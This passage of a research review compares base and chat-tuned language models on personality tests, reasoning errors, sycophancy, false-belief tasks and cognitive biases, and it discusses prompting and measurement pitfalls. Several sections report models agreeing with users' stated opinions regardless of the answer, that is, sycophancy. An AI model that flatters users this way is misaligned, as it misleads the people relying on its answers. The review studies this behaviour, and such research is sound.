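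*Worked examples*, a few questions with answers placed before the real question, show a base model that an answer should come next and what form it should take. They do little harm in a test of capability, because the answer to one arithmetic problem doesn't give away the next, but in a test of propensity they can create the tendency being tested. If a simulated assistant agrees with the user in three examples, the most likely continuation is that it agrees again. The order of the examples can also change a model's answers. Examples are safer if they come from an unrelated subject, have answers balanced across the options, and are reshuffled between trials.

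A researcher can also write the prompt as a plain-text dialogue, with "User:" before the question and "Assistant:" before the space for the reply. This format establishes what kind of document the base model is continuing but leaves the content of the reply open. The base model may confuse the two roles or go on to write the user's next message, so the researcher has to cut the output at the end of the reply. The label "Assistant" also makes the reply depend on how assistants appear in the training text. The test then measures what the base model predicts an assistant would say, which may differ from how it continues a diary or a forum thread.

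*Prefilling* goes further and supplies the first words of the reply, for example "Looking back on this conversation, I feel". Both models then continue from the same point, and a chat-tuned model has less chance to refuse. A later section describes a study of expressed distress that uses this method. Its drawback is that the opening may be one the model would hardly ever write. The probability of reaching a behaviour through a given opening is

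$$P(\text{opening}) \times P(\text{behaviour} \mid \text{opening})$$

and prefilling measures only the second factor. Suppose both models express distress half the time after a certain opening, but the base model writes that opening in 1 reply in 20 and the chat-tuned model in 1 in 10,000. Prefilling would show no difference, although the base model would reach distress by this route 500 times as often. Several paraphrased openings guard against a result that depends on one phrase, but they don't restore the missing factor.

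Developers train chat-tuned models on a *chat template*, a fixed layout with special markers where each turn begins and ends. A base model may have seen these markers rarely or never. Researchers can give both models the same plain text, then run the chat-tuned model again with its template. Suppose the base model agrees with a user's false claim in 10 per cent of plain-text trials, while the chat-tuned model does so in 12 per cent without the template and 40 per cent with it. Most of the change then appears only when the model is answering as an assistant. If the chat-tuned model instead agreed in 38 per cent of plain-text trials, the change would extend to ordinary text as well. Researchers could not distinguish these two cases if they compared only the base model in plain text with the chat-tuned model in its template. However, the plain-text run tests the chat-tuned model outside the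 setting in which people use it.

### What the personality tests measured

*Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known comparison of base and chat-tuned models on personality tests, and it scored fixed answers. The study gave 18 models two questionnaires on the "Big Five" traits (extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism and openness), one with 300 items and one with 44. Each model got each item 1,250 times, once for every combination of 50 short descriptions of a person, five ways of introducing the item and five ways of presenting the answer scale.

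They wanted to know whether the scores measured anything before asking what the scores were. One check was reliability, meaning whether answers to items about the same trait vary together. The usual statistic is Cronbach's alpha:

$$\alpha = \frac{k}{k-1}\left(1 - \frac{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}{\sigma_X^2}\right)$$

Here $k$ is the number of items, $\sigma_i^2$ is the variance of the answers to item $i$ and $\sigma_X^2$ is the variance of the total score. Alpha is close to 1 if the answers rise and fall together, close to 0 if they are unrelated, and negative if they tend to move in opposite directions. Serapio-García and colleagues treated 0.7 as the minimum acceptable value. They also checked validity, in part by correlating each trait's scores on the two questionnaires.

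Tuning made a much larger difference than size. The chat-tuned Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters had alphas between 0.76 and 0.85, and its scores on the two questionnaires had an average correlation of 0.59. The Llama 2 base model with 70 billion parameters had no alpha above 0.07, and its average correlation was zero. Among chat-tuned models of the same family, reliability generally improved with size, but among base models it did not. But the chat-tuned Mistral 7B was still unreliable, with alphas from 0.29 to 0.53.

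Google's PaLM with 62 billion parameters gave a stranger result. The base model's alphas ranged from −0.55 to 0.67 and those of its tuned version, Flan-PaLM, from 0.84 to 0.96, yet two other reliability statistics were about equally high for both models. Guttman's lambda-6, which reflects how well the answers to each item can be predicted from the answers to the rest, was at least 0.92 for the base model. McDonald's omega, which estimates how much of the variation comes from a common factor, was about 1.

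The base model's answers were therefore far from random, but the pattern in them may not have reflected personality. Questionnaires of this kind usually include some items that count towards a trait and others that count against it. If some prompts pushed the model towards high numbers on every item, each answer would be easy to predict from the others, but the two kinds of item would cancel out in the total. This is a conjecture, but it fits the correlation of only 0.05 between the base model's scores on the two questionnaires.

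The prompts also favoured the tuned models. Each prompt began with an instruction to respond in a way that matched the description of a person, and tuning teaches models to follow instructions. Serapio-García and colleagues suggest that the abilities behind instruction-following and language understanding also produced the better personality measurements. The results show that these questionnaires could not measure a personality in most of the base models, but not that the base models lacked stable tendencies or that tuning created the ones it made measurable. The lower neuroticism scores of the chat-tuned Llama 2 and Mixtral models are also weak evidence that tuning changed this trait, because the base models' scores were too unreliable for comparison.

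Newer work has narrowed the gap by using prompts that suit base models. In *MindShift*, Vasiliuk, Abdullaeva and colleagues (2025) adapted the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory, a clinical test with 567 true-or-false statements. They wrote each prompt as a first-person account of someone reviewing a test result, rather than as a question, and stopped just before the word "true" or "false". They then added sentences describing, for example, a pessimistic person, and checked whether the depression score moved in the expected direction. For the large chat-tuned versions of Qwen 2 and Llama 3, scores moved as expected in 95 to 100 per cent of cases. Versions without instruction tuning were only about 4 per cent less accurate on average.

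The smaller gap may come from the prompt, the newer models or the easier task. The *MindShift* test shows that a model can answer as a described person would, which is closer to a capability than to a tendency of its own. The inventory's built-in checks for careless answering are useful in any such comparison. Vasiliuk and colleagues excluded a chat-tuned Falcon model based on these checks because it had answered "true" to 96 per cent of the statements, so tuned models need the same checks as base models.

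*FATE-5* (2026), a study of how to control personality in models, uses separate questionnaires for training and testing and adds an evaluation in dialogue. It takes these steps because of the known problems with wording and with test items in pretraining data. Ye and colleagues conclude in their review that studies that only give a test and report the scores have limited scientific value.

### Chat text in recent base models

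All these comparisons assume that the base model has had no training in how an assistant talks, which is true of recent models only in a narrow sense. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, people have posted large numbers of chatbot conversations online, and later web crawls can pick them up. The amount of this text is hard to measure because much of it is unlabelled. A recent base model can often write a typical assistant's reply if the prompt looks like a chat log, or even like code that calls a commercial chatbot.

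Some developers also add instruction data on purpose. The mid-training mix for Olmo 3 included roughly 6 billion tokens of instructions, ten times as many as the SFT dataset in Šekrst's example. A base model may therefore have been trained on more instruction text than some chat-tuned models are during SFT. Labels can be uncertain in other ways too. The next section discusses doubts about whether a model that Anthropic described as having "zero RLHF steps" was a base model.

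Comparing a matched pair can therefore correctly place a behaviour in pretraining even if the behaviour began with the tuning of a different model. Suppose preference tuning made an early chatbot flatter its users, the users posted their conversations, and a later base model learned to predict such replies. The later model would flatter users before any tuning of its own. Chatbot text can also spread through SFT. Rozado considers whether ChatGPT's political leanings reached other models through tuning data that ChatGPT had written, but doubts that this could account for every model he tested.

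Assistant-like behaviour in a recent base model may come from human writing, earlier chatbots or mid-training. Its absence under a range of suitable prompts is more informative than it would have been in 2020, because the model had more opportunity to learn it. A report of such an absence therefore needs to give the model's training history as well as the test's detection limit.

Models trained only on older text have no transcripts of modern chatbots in their training data. One example is Pythia, which was trained on the Pile, a text collection from 2020. Ceron and colleagues included its 12-billion-parameter version in their political study. But older text still contains help forums, interviews and fiction about talking machines. Older models are also weaker, so they more often fail to answer at all, and good matched pairs of base and chat-tuned models are harder to find. Pythia's developers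 released no chat-tuned version, although Databricks later made one called Dolly.

Two other designs would separate the causes better. Where developers publish intermediate checkpoints, as they did for Olmo 3, researchers can test the model before and after mid-training. This isolates the effect of the mid-training mix, including its instruction data, but any chatbot text from the web remains in the training data of both checkpoints. To isolate the effect of that text, researchers would have to train two otherwise identical base models, one with chatbot conversations in its training data and one without.

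### A checklist for a fair comparison

1. Give both models the same plain text, and run the chat-tuned model again with its template.
2. Report how often each model gives a usable answer, and count refusals separately from incoherent replies. Do not fill the gaps.
3. Include control questions with known answers in the same format, and compare tendencies only in models that pass.
4. Reword each question, reverse its meaning and shuffle the options.
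5. Compare the scores with those of random answers, and check their reliability before interpreting their level.
6. Use at least one method that lets the models write freely.
7. State the date of the newest pretraining text and any instruction data in mid-training, as far as the developer has disclosed them.
8. Where no case turns up, give the lowest rate that the test could have detected.

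## Evidence from model sizes and generations

Much of the early evidence on how tuning changes a model's behaviour came from comparing one company's models across sizes and release dates. These comparisons can show when a behaviour appeared or disappeared, but they are weaker evidence about the cause, because developers usually change several things between models.

### Reasoning errors that grew and then vanished

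Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2023), in *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models*, gave OpenAI's models, from GPT-1 to GPT-4, 150 tasks in the style of the Cognitive Reflection Test, a psychological test of short problems that each have a tempting wrong answer. In one, a colony of bats doubles every day and fills a cave after 60 days, and the question is when the cave was half full. The answer is 59 days, because the colony doubles on the last day, but many people halve 60 and say 30. The team used new versions of the problems because the originals were probably in the models' training text.

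The models also got 50 "semantic illusions", questions with a false assumption, such as where on their bodies whales have their gills. For comparison, the team recruited 500 people online, gave each of them four tasks, and excluded 45 who admitted to using a language model or another aid. They sorted the answers into correct ones, intuitive errors (the tempting wrong answer) and all other errors. The results for the 150 reflection tasks were:

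| | Correct | Intuitive error | Other error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 curie | 15% | 21% | 64% |
| GPT-3 text-davinci-003 | 5% | 80% | 15% |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 59% | 15% | 26% |
| ChatGPT-4 | 96% | 0% | 4% |
| People | 38% | 55% | 7% |

Models smaller or older than curie made intuitive errors less than 5 per cent of the time, mostly because they did not understand the questions. GPT-1, for example, answered the bat problem with "a lot". The davinci family, the largest GPT-3 models, made intuitive errors 70 to 90 per cent of the time, more often than people did. The rate dropped to 15 per cent in ChatGPT-3.5 and to zero in ChatGPT-4. The pattern was similar for the semantic illusions, where text-davinci-003 accepted the false assumption 72 per cent of the time and ChatGPT-4 answered correctly 88 per cent of the time.

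The rise fits this report's earlier warning that a tendency may seem to appear with size only because small models can't follow the question. A model has to understand that something doubles and that the question asks about half before it can make the tempting mistake. When a model accepted a false assumption in one of the illusions, Hagendorff and colleagues took the precaution of asking it separately for the relevant fact. They counted the original answer as an intuitive error only if the model gave the fact correctly.

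Scores for correct answers need similar care. One type of task asks how long 4 people need to tailor 4 jackets if 7 people tailor 7 jackets in 7 hours. The answer is 7 hours, so a model can get it right by simply repeating the most frequent number. *Human-Like Intuitive Behavior and Reasoning Biases Emerged in Language Models* (Hagendorff and Fabi, 2023) reports results on similar tasks for models from several developers. GPT-Neo, a weak model with 2.7 billion parameters, got 56 per cent of this type right, while text-davinci-003 got 12 per cent.

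Their results also show that pretraining alone can produce intuitive errors and that chat tuning does not always remove them. Two base models, Meta's LLaMA with 7 billion parameters and the much larger BLOOM, made intuitive errors on 63 and 56 per cent of the 200 tasks, respectively. OPT, another base model of about LLaMA's size, did so on only 26 per cent and mostly gave other wrong answers, so parameter count alone does not predict the behaviour. Open Assistant, a chat-tuned model, made intuitive errors on 47 per cent of the tasks and got only 14 per cent right.

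### Whether chat tuning ended the errors

It is tempting to read the drop between text-davinci-003 and ChatGPT-3.5 as the effect of turning a base model into an assistant. But text-davinci-003 was not a base model. OpenAI's list of its models gives the following history. The company started from a base model called code-davinci-002 and tuned it on human-written examples and highly rated model replies to make text-davinci-002. The next version, text-davinci-003, had reinforcement learning with a reward model. OpenAI then tuned that version for chat, which produced ChatGPT-3.5. (A model called simply davinci-002, released in 2023, is a separate base model.)

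The change from 5 to 59 per cent correct therefore came between two models that OpenAI had already tuned with human feedback. If the published history is complete, further tuning probably caused the change, but OpenAI has not said what that tuning contained. Hagendorff and colleagues doubt that size was the reason, since the two models are probably about equally large. They suggest that ChatGPT may have been trained on similar puzzles, or helped by a new form of RLHF in which human trainers wrote both sides of a conversation. Hagendorff and Fabi think that training on such puzzles is unlikely and that training on written-out reasoning in general is a better explanation. GPT-4 also differs from its predecessors in pretraining, so its score is even weaker evidence about the effect of tuning.

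Written reasoning was the most visible difference between the two models. ChatGPT-3.5 worked through the problem in 97 per cent of its replies, whereas text-davinci-003 usually gave a short phrase. Hagendorff and colleagues tested whether written reasoning explained the gap by changing its use in both models. When they told text-davinci-003 to use algebra, its intuitive errors fell from 80 to 29 per cent and its correct answers rose from 5 to 28 per cent. Many of the avoided errors became errors of other kinds, which rose from 15 to 43 per cent.

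When the ChatGPT models were told to give the shortest possible answer without explanation, ChatGPT-3.5's accuracy did not change significantly, but ChatGPT-4's fell by 7 points to 88 per cent, and intuitive errors reappeared in 10 per cent of its answers. Writing out the reasoning helped, but it can't account for most of the difference between text-davinci-003 and its successors.

Worked examples in the prompt brought text-davinci-003's accuracy much closer to theirs without changing its parameters. Two solved examples raised its accuracy from 2 to 92 per cent on tasks like the one about jackets. Seven raised it from 12 to 92 per cent on doubling tasks, and thirty raised it from zero to about 78 per cent on price puzzles. But each type of task has a simple rule, such as repeating the stated time or subtracting one day from the total. These results show that the model could pick up such a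 rule from its prompt, but not that it understood the problem.

The semantic illusions have no common rule of this kind, but examples still helped. With ten or more examples, correct answers rose from 18 to over 64 per cent. A simple instruction to check the question for invalid assumptions raised them to 54 per cent. However, every example contained a false assumption, so a model that had learned to object to every question would also have improved. Including some questions without errors would have tested for this.

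Hagendorff and Fabi also reworded the reflection tasks to remove the trap, and text-davinci-003 then got 95 per cent right. But in all three types of task, the right answer to the reworded version is also the tempting wrong answer to the original. In one original, a rice cooker and a food processor cost $200 together and the processor costs $40 more than the cooker, so the cooker costs $80. In the reworded version the processor costs $40, so the cooker costs $160. A model that ignored the difference in wording would do well on the reworded tasks and badly on the originals. The experiment does show that text-davinci-003 could do the arithmetic.

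The comparison between generations also involved different prompts. Hagendorff and Fabi put "Question:" and "Answer:" around each task for the older models, but gave the chat models OpenAI's default instruction to be a helpful assistant. In their paper, ChatGPT got 78 per cent of the reflection tasks right, compared with 59 per cent in their study with Kosinski, which used different versions of the tasks. Because these two results for nominally the same model differ by 19 points, the exact size of the jump between generations means little, but ChatGPT clearly did better than text-davinci-003 in both studies.

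Chat models that avoid the tempting answer can still reason badly. *(Ir)rationality and cognitive biases in large language models* (2024) tested models on other reasoning tasks. GPT-3.5 gave the highest share of answers with a known human bias, at only 21.7 per cent, and most of the models' wrong answers did not match a human bias. The tasks differ too much to compare that figure with the 80 per cent for text-davinci-003, but the finding agrees with the table above, where ChatGPT-3.5 made more other errors than intuitive ones.

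Base models already made the intuitive errors in these experiments, so the errors are unlikely to be an artefact of tuning. They became more common as models improved, then less common. The drop was sudden on the measure used, but it scored only one answer per question, so nobody knows whether the probability of the right answer had already been rising.

### Sycophancy by size and by amount of tuning

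Perez and colleagues at Anthropic varied size and tuning separately in *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022). They tested models with up to 52 billion parameters after different numbers of RLHF steps (parameter updates), including zero. In their sycophancy test, a person gives a short biography with an opinion, then asks the model to choose between two answers to a question on politics, philosophy or language-processing research. For example, a researcher called Alice says she doesn't think her field is on the wrong track, then asks the model whether it is. The questions have no agreed answer, and a model that ignored the biography would match the person's view about half the time.

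In tests by Perez and colleagues, larger models matched the user's view much more often. At 52 billion parameters, more than 90 per cent of answers on philosophy and research agreed with the user. The number of RLHF steps made little difference, and models with none were also sycophantic. On political questions, the effect of RLHF was inconsistent. At 22 billion parameters, sycophancy fell slightly with more RLHF, while at 52 billion the model without any was among the least sycophantic. They suggested that pretraining could explain the result, because online discussions often take place between people who agree, and added that RLHF did not remove the tendency.

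This result depends on what counts as sycophancy. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) tests a 52-billion-parameter assistant from the same work during reinforcement learning. The assistant's feedback on users' work and its answers to factual questions became more sycophantic, but its tendency to repeat a user's mistake showed no clear trend. A later section covers sycophancy at each stage of training in more detail.

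The high scores at zero steps surprised a pseudonymous researcher, nostalgebraist. The prompt contained only the question, with the labels "Human:" and "Assistant:", and gave little reason to expect this particular assistant to agree with the person. A well-calibrated base model should therefore have spread its probability more evenly. To check, nostalgebraist ran the test on several OpenAI models, first on 200 to 400 questions about language-processing research for each one. The average probability of the answer that matched the user's view was:

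| Model | Training | Agreement with user |
|---|---|---|
| davinci | Base | 49% |
| code-davinci-002 | Base | 57% |
| davinci-instruct-beta | SFT | 53% |
| text-davinci-001 | Tuned on examples and highly rated replies | 60% |
| text-davinci-002 | Tuned on examples and highly rated replies | 95% |
| text-davinci-003 | Reinforcement learning from human feedback | 93% |

In 2023, nostalgebraist repeated the work more carefully in *openai api base models are not sycophantic at any size*. The base models again stayed close to 50 per cent, and their agreement did not rise with size. Perez and colleagues had used a slightly different prompt, in which the assistant's reply already began with "I believe the best answer is". With that wording, davinci agreed with the user 56.7 per cent of the time and the newer base model davinci-002 52.6 per cent. Another user reported 56.7 per cent for the base version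 of GPT-4. Results were similar when nostalgebraist used Perez and colleagues' scoring method, which counts how often the sycophantic answer is the more probable one, so the scoring method does not explain the disagreement.

OpenAI made text-davinci-002 from code-davinci-002, so comparing those two rows of the table gives better evidence for an effect of tuning than the rest of the series does. Agreement rose from 57 per cent in the base model to 95 per cent in the tuned one. Text-davinci-001 went through the same kind of training but reached only 60 per cent, so the general method of tuning did not by itself determine the result. The two tuned models had different base models. They may also have been trained on different data from human raters, which nostalgebraist thinks might explain the gap.

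Anthropic's zero-step models remain a puzzle. One proposed explanation is that they had already learned to act as an assistant before any RLHF, through context distillation. Anthropic had used this method in earlier work to train a model to behave as if it had read a prompt even when the prompt was absent. The prompt contained fourteen conversations with a polite and helpful assistant, so a model trained this way would not be a true base model. But Perez replied that the team had not used context distillation for these models, and the paper calls them pretrained language models.

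The best available evidence therefore suggests that Anthropic's models were base models, although the company has not released them for others to test. Their pretraining text may have differed from that of OpenAI's models in how people in a dialogue respond to each other. Perez also acknowledged that the team had looked at only one bare prompt and that others might give different results. If sycophancy depends on the training text or the prompt, it is too general to say that base models are or are not sycophantic.

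The size trend in base models also appears in models from a third developer, Google. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models*, gave the same three sets of questions to Google's PaLM models. The base models' sycophancy rose by 19.8 per cent from 8 to 62 billion parameters, and by another 10 per cent from 62 to 540 billion. Instruction tuning increased it at every size, by an average of 26 per cent for the smallest model. This tuning did not reward models for matching human preferences, so a model can become more sycophantic without RLHF. Wei, Huang and colleagues suggest that the instruction data may not have taught the models to distinguish a user's opinion from a user's instruction.

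Larger models may agree with the user more often partly because they are better at working out which option fits the opinion in the biography. If so, part of the trend reflects reading comprehension, much as it did for the bat problem. Researchers could separate comprehension from the tendency to agree by also asking the model, as a control, which option the person in the biography would choose.

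### Why later studies disagree about size

The relationship between model size and sycophancy is much less uniform in newer model series than in Anthropic's and Google's models. *When Large Language Models contradict humans?* (2023) reports that larger Llama 2 and Yi models agreed more with users' opinions, but that agreement differed little by size in Falcon and Orca 2. In *From Yes-Men to Truth-Tellers* (2024), larger Qwen models gave in more when a user challenged their answer to a factual question, while larger Llama 2 models were no more resistant than smaller ones. In 2026, Shapira and colleagues still described sycophancy as tending to rise with model size, citing the work on Anthropic's and Google's models.

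Two other studies found the opposite of the 2022 trend. In *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (2025), larger models took more turns to give way to a user and changed their position less often. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) reports that larger models were more likely to keep a correct answer when the user stated a wrong opinion. Models of every size and family were still less accurate when the prompt included a wrong opinion.

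The difference between opinion questions and factual questions may explain part of the conflict. A larger model may be better at recognising the user's view, and on an opinion question there is no correct answer to weigh against agreeing. On a factual question, a larger model is more likely to assign the correct answer a high probability, so pressure from the user is less likely to change its reply. The Qwen result doesn't fit this explanation, because the larger Qwen models could answer more of the questions correctly but still gave in to pressure more often. The developer's choice of tuning data could also outweigh any effect of size.

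A trend across one company's chat-tuned models is hard to interpret, even when it is smooth, because the tuning may differ between models. The company may collect new feedback for its largest models, train them for longer or correct a fault that users noticed in the previous release. Wei, Huang and colleagues saw little sycophancy in early tests of ChatGPT and Google's Bard, and suggested that extra tuning data or hidden instructions in the prompt might be responsible. The best models for studying size are base models trained on the same text in the same order, as the Pythia models were. Comparing them can show the effect of size under one training recipe, but not the effect of tuning.

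### False beliefs in 41 open models

Testing many models from different developers lets researchers estimate the effects of size and tuning together. In *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026) tested 41 open-weight models from five families, 21 of them instruction-tuned. They used a written version of the false-belief task, which psychologists use to study whether people can keep track of what someone else believes.

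In one story, David puts wine in the garage and goes out, and Marta moves it to the fridge while he is away. The story ends with "David thinks the wine is in the", and a reader who keeps track of David's knowledge will expect "garage". In versions where David is present when the wine is moved, the right continuation is "fridge". Each of the 12 stories had 16 versions, which also varied which place the story mentioned first and last, and whether the final sentence described what the character thought or where he looked.

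This design avoids several of the problems described above. All the models got the same plain text, and none had to follow an instruction. The team also measured the log-odds of the two places instead of recording only the more probable one.

For 14 of the 41 models, the character's knowledge had a statistically significant effect on the log-odds, always in the right direction. The other 27 may have the ability too, since a small effect is easy to miss with only 12 stories and an analysis of all the models together found an effect. Average accuracy was 56.4 per cent, not far above the 50 per cent expected from guessing. The best models reached 74.5 per cent and people 82.7 per cent.

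Trott and colleagues used a regression to predict accuracy from the number of parameters, the amount of training text and whether the model was instruction-tuned. Only the number of parameters had a significant effect: ten times as many parameters went with about 8 percentage points more accuracy. Together, the three factors explained 44 per cent of the variation between models. The trend with size had clear exceptions. The OLMo 2 model with 13 billion parameters scored highest, ahead of a model from the same family with 32 billion. The smaller model's base and tuned versions did about equally well.

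In a separate test of seven larger models, with roughly 47 to 72 billion parameters, the character's knowledge affected the responses of all seven. But their accuracy ranged from 57.8 to 73.4 per cent, so none did better than the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2. Size seems to have made some sensitivity to beliefs more likely without raising accuracy to the human level. The sample contained no closed commercial models, which may do better.

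The team also found that people and models share a bias. Both were more likely to name the original place when the last sentence was about where the character "thinks" the object is than when it was about where he looks for it. The word "thinks" often suggests that a belief may be wrong, and a model could learn this association from ordinary text. The effect's strength in people was close to the middle of the range for the models. Like the intuitive errors on the reflection tasks, this human-like bias grew with model size in a sample that included many base models.

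Plain-text prompts could have put the tuned models at a disadvantage, so Trott and colleagues retested the 21 tuned models using each developer's chat template, with the last sentence rewritten as a question and the start of an answer. Average accuracy rose from 59.4 to 62 per cent, a small but statistically significant improvement, and the best models did not improve. The prompt format therefore does not explain why tuning had so little effect in the main analysis.

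These results are evidence against a large general effect of tuning on the task, but they do not rule out smaller or more specific effects. The models differ in many ways besides the three factors in the regression. For instance, all the Pythia models in the sample are base models. Because models from the same family share much of their training, the sample contains far fewer than 41 independent cases. Opposite effects can also cancel out in an average. If tuning added five points in one family and took away five in another, the regression could show no effect, while comparing each tuned model with its own base model would show both.

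## Matched pairs: reasoning biases, moral choices and expressed distress

Comparing each tuned model with its own base model keeps opposite effects from cancelling out in an average. The two models in a matched pair have the same architecture, number of parameters and pretraining text. If they behave differently on the same test under the same conditions, something the developer did after pretraining caused the difference.

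A difference between a base model and its chat-tuned version can have several causes, since the pair shows only the combined result of every stage of post-training and all its data. The prompts often differ as well, because researchers tend to give the chat-tuned model its template and the base model plain text. In *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026), both models in each of five pairs receive the same bytes as input, so only their parameters differ. This rules out different prompts as an explanation, although a format that suits the tuned model may still confuse the base model.

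### Sure gains, decoys and believable conclusions

Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Instructed to Bias*, tested base and tuned models for three biases that psychologists had found in people. One is the certainty effect, a preference for a sure gain over a risky one that is worth more on average. In the first version of one item, option A is a 20 per cent chance of $4,000, worth $800 on average, and option B is a 25 per cent chance of $3,000, worth $750. The second version multiplies both chances by four, so A becomes an 80 per cent chance of $4,000, worth $3,200 on average, and B becomes $3,000 for certain. People tend to choose A in the first version and B in the second.

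Caution alone can't explain that switch. Let $u$ be the value a person places on a sum of money, with $u(0) = 0$. If the person weighs values by their probabilities, choosing A in the first version means that

$$0.20\,u(4000) > 0.25\,u(3000)$$

Multiplying both sides by four gives $0.80\,u(4000) > u(3000)$, so the same person should choose A again. A very cautious person would choose B both times and show no certainty effect. The bias score therefore measures only the change between versions:

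$$\text{bias score} = \frac{\text{target choices in treatment}}{N_T} - \frac{\text{target choices in control}}{N_C}$$

The treatment items contain the feature that triggers the bias in people, and the control items omit it. $N_T$ and $N_C$ are the numbers of treatment and control items, and the target is the option the bias should favour, here B. A model that chose B in 90 per cent of treatment items and 70 per cent of control items would score 0.20. Scores run from −1 to 1, and a positive score means that the feature shifts the model's choices in the same direction as people's.

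The second bias, belief bias, is the habit of judging an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. "All diamonds are gems, some gems are transparent, so some diamonds are transparent" is invalid, although its conclusion is true. The control items are arguments of the same form about invented things such as "zint" and "thade", so beliefs cannot help. Itzhak and colleagues calculated one score for valid arguments with believable conclusions and another for invalid arguments with unbelievable ones. Each score is the gain in correct answers over the control items.

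The third bias, the decoy effect, affects choices between products. A model first chooses between two phones, one cheap and one better but more expensive. The treatment adds a third phone that is clearly worse than one of them, the target, but not clearly worse than the other. Nobody should want the third phone, but its presence tends to make people choose the target, which it resembles. This bias also has two scores, one for when the target is the more expensive product and one for when it is the cheaper.

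| Model | Certainty | Belief, valid arguments | Belief, invalid arguments | Decoy, expensive target | Decoy, cheaper target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| davinci (base) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.04 | −0.15 | −0.17 |
| text-davinci-002 (tuned) | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.55 | −0.13 | −0.08 |
| text-davinci-003 (tuned) | 0.67 | 0.21 | 0.65 | −0.02 | 0.08 |
| T5 (base) | 0.09 | −0.03 | 0.03 | 0.02 | −0.15 |
| Flan-T5 (tuned) | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.39 | −0.18 | 0.20 |
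| Mistral (base) | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.03 | −0.05 |
| Mistral-Instruct (tuned) | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.31 | 0.24 | −0.03 |

Every tuned model has higher certainty and belief scores than the base model from its family. Text-davinci-003's certainty score of 0.67 means that it chose option B 67 percentage points more often when B was a sure thing. Most differences between base and tuned models were statistically significant, but the rise in T5's certainty score from 0.09 to 0.17 was not.

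Among the three GPT-3 models, only the rise from 0.24 to 0.67 compares a model with one trained from it, because text-davinci-002 does not descend from davinci. Itzhak and colleagues take this rise as a sign that RLHF can strengthen biases, but they note that OpenAI has not published enough about the training to isolate the cause.

T5 and Mistral give cleaner comparisons. Google made Flan-T5 by training the 11-billion-parameter T5 on language tasks phrased as instructions, and it published the procedure. The training used no human ratings, yet the score for valid arguments rose from −0.03 to 0.50. PaLM's sycophancy also rose after instruction tuning alone. T5 is an unusual base model, though. It was pretrained to fill gaps in text rather than predict the next token, so a question followed by "Answer:" suits it poorly.

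### How much of the gap comes from the scoring

Itzhak and colleagues scored the two kinds of model differently. They read the tuned models' choices from their written answers. The base models tended to continue the prompt with more questions, so the team compared the probabilities of a fixed set of answers. They also corrected for answers that are likely regardless of the question, by dividing each answer's probability after the full prompt by its probability after "Answer:" alone.

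The correction can change which answer counts as the choice. Suppose a base model gives "Option B" a probability of 30 per cent after the question and 25 per cent after "Answer:" alone, while "Option A" gets 20 and 10 per cent. The ratios are 1.2 for B and 2 for A, so the program records A, although the model was more likely to write B. Small trials on tuned models gave similar results with and without the correction, which is somewhat reassuring, but Itzhak and colleagues still list the difference in scoring among the study's limitations.

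A base model's near-zero score is also ambiguous for the reason given in the section on fair comparison: a model that ignores the question shows no bias. The decoy scores provide a check on this. Davinci nearly always chose whichever option came last. The team used every order of the options, so a model with that habit would pick the target in half of the control items, which have two options, and in a third of the treatment items, which have three. Its score would be

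$$\frac{1}{3} - \frac{1}{2} \approx -0.17$$

Davinci scored −0.15 and −0.17 on the decoy items, the same result that random choices would give. A score of zero on these items is therefore well above chance. Text-davinci-002's scores of −0.13 and −0.08 may mean only that its choices depended slightly more on the products. On the certainty items, both versions of each item have two options, so random choices would produce a score of exactly zero, which is what davinci got.

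Flan-T5's negative score has a different cause. The model chose the more expensive product almost every time even without a decoy, so adding one could not increase that choice. When the decoy cost even more, the model sometimes chose the decoy. Tuning had given Flan-T5 a strong preference for high prices, and although this is a kind of bias, it counted in the decoy score as the opposite of the human pattern. The mixed decoy results are weak evidence about whether tuning makes models more like people.

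Tests with worked examples give better evidence that base models may have had some of these tendencies already. The team added a few unrelated questions with answers, such as whether to choose a white or a black shirt, to show the format without hinting at the bias. Base Mistral's certainty score then rose from 0.03 to 0.31, slightly above the 0.29 that Mistral-Instruct had scored without examples. Mistral-Instruct's own score also rose with examples, so a gap may remain under equal conditions. But base Mistral clearly showed some certainty effect, which its score without examples would have led researchers to attribute to tuning. The other base models' scores stayed low even with examples, so either tuning added the biases to those models or a few examples were not enough to bring them out.

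Part of the belief bias may be a side effect of growing ability. Among the GPT-3 models, the more accurately a model judged arguments, the more its beliefs affected its judgments. A model that cannot follow an argument does not use the plausibility of its conclusion either. GPT-4 was an exception, judging 84 per cent of the arguments correctly but with lower belief-bias scores than text-davinci-003. Hagendorff and colleagues found a similar rise and fall in intuitive errors. Better reasoning did not remove every bias, however. On the decoy items with an expensive target, GPT-4 scored 0.38, the highest decoy score of any model in the study.

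Model size had no consistent effect. Itzhak and colleagues compared Flan-T5 models with 3 and 11 billion parameters, and the larger one scored higher on three of the five bias measures and lower on two. One of the decreases was not an improvement, because the larger model accepted more invalid arguments about invented objects, which were the control items. The bias score subtracts one accuracy from another, so it can change when accuracy on the control items changes, even if the influence of beliefs doesn't.

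### Advice to do nothing, and advice to say "no"

Choices between lotteries can be checked for consistency, but moral dilemmas often have no agreed answer, so Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, instead tested whether morally irrelevant features of a question changed the answer. Their first study gave 22 dilemmas to 285 people from a representative US sample and to four chat-tuned models: GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1-Instruct. Thirteen were moral dilemmas, such as whether to report wrongdoing at work, and nine set a person's own interest against that of a group, such as whether to save water in a drought.

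People show *omission bias*: they judge harm from acting more harshly than equal harm from doing nothing. The models showed this bias more strongly than people do. Dolan (2025) reports in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice* that the models preferred inaction whether or not acting would break a moral rule, so respect for such rules alone would not explain the preference.

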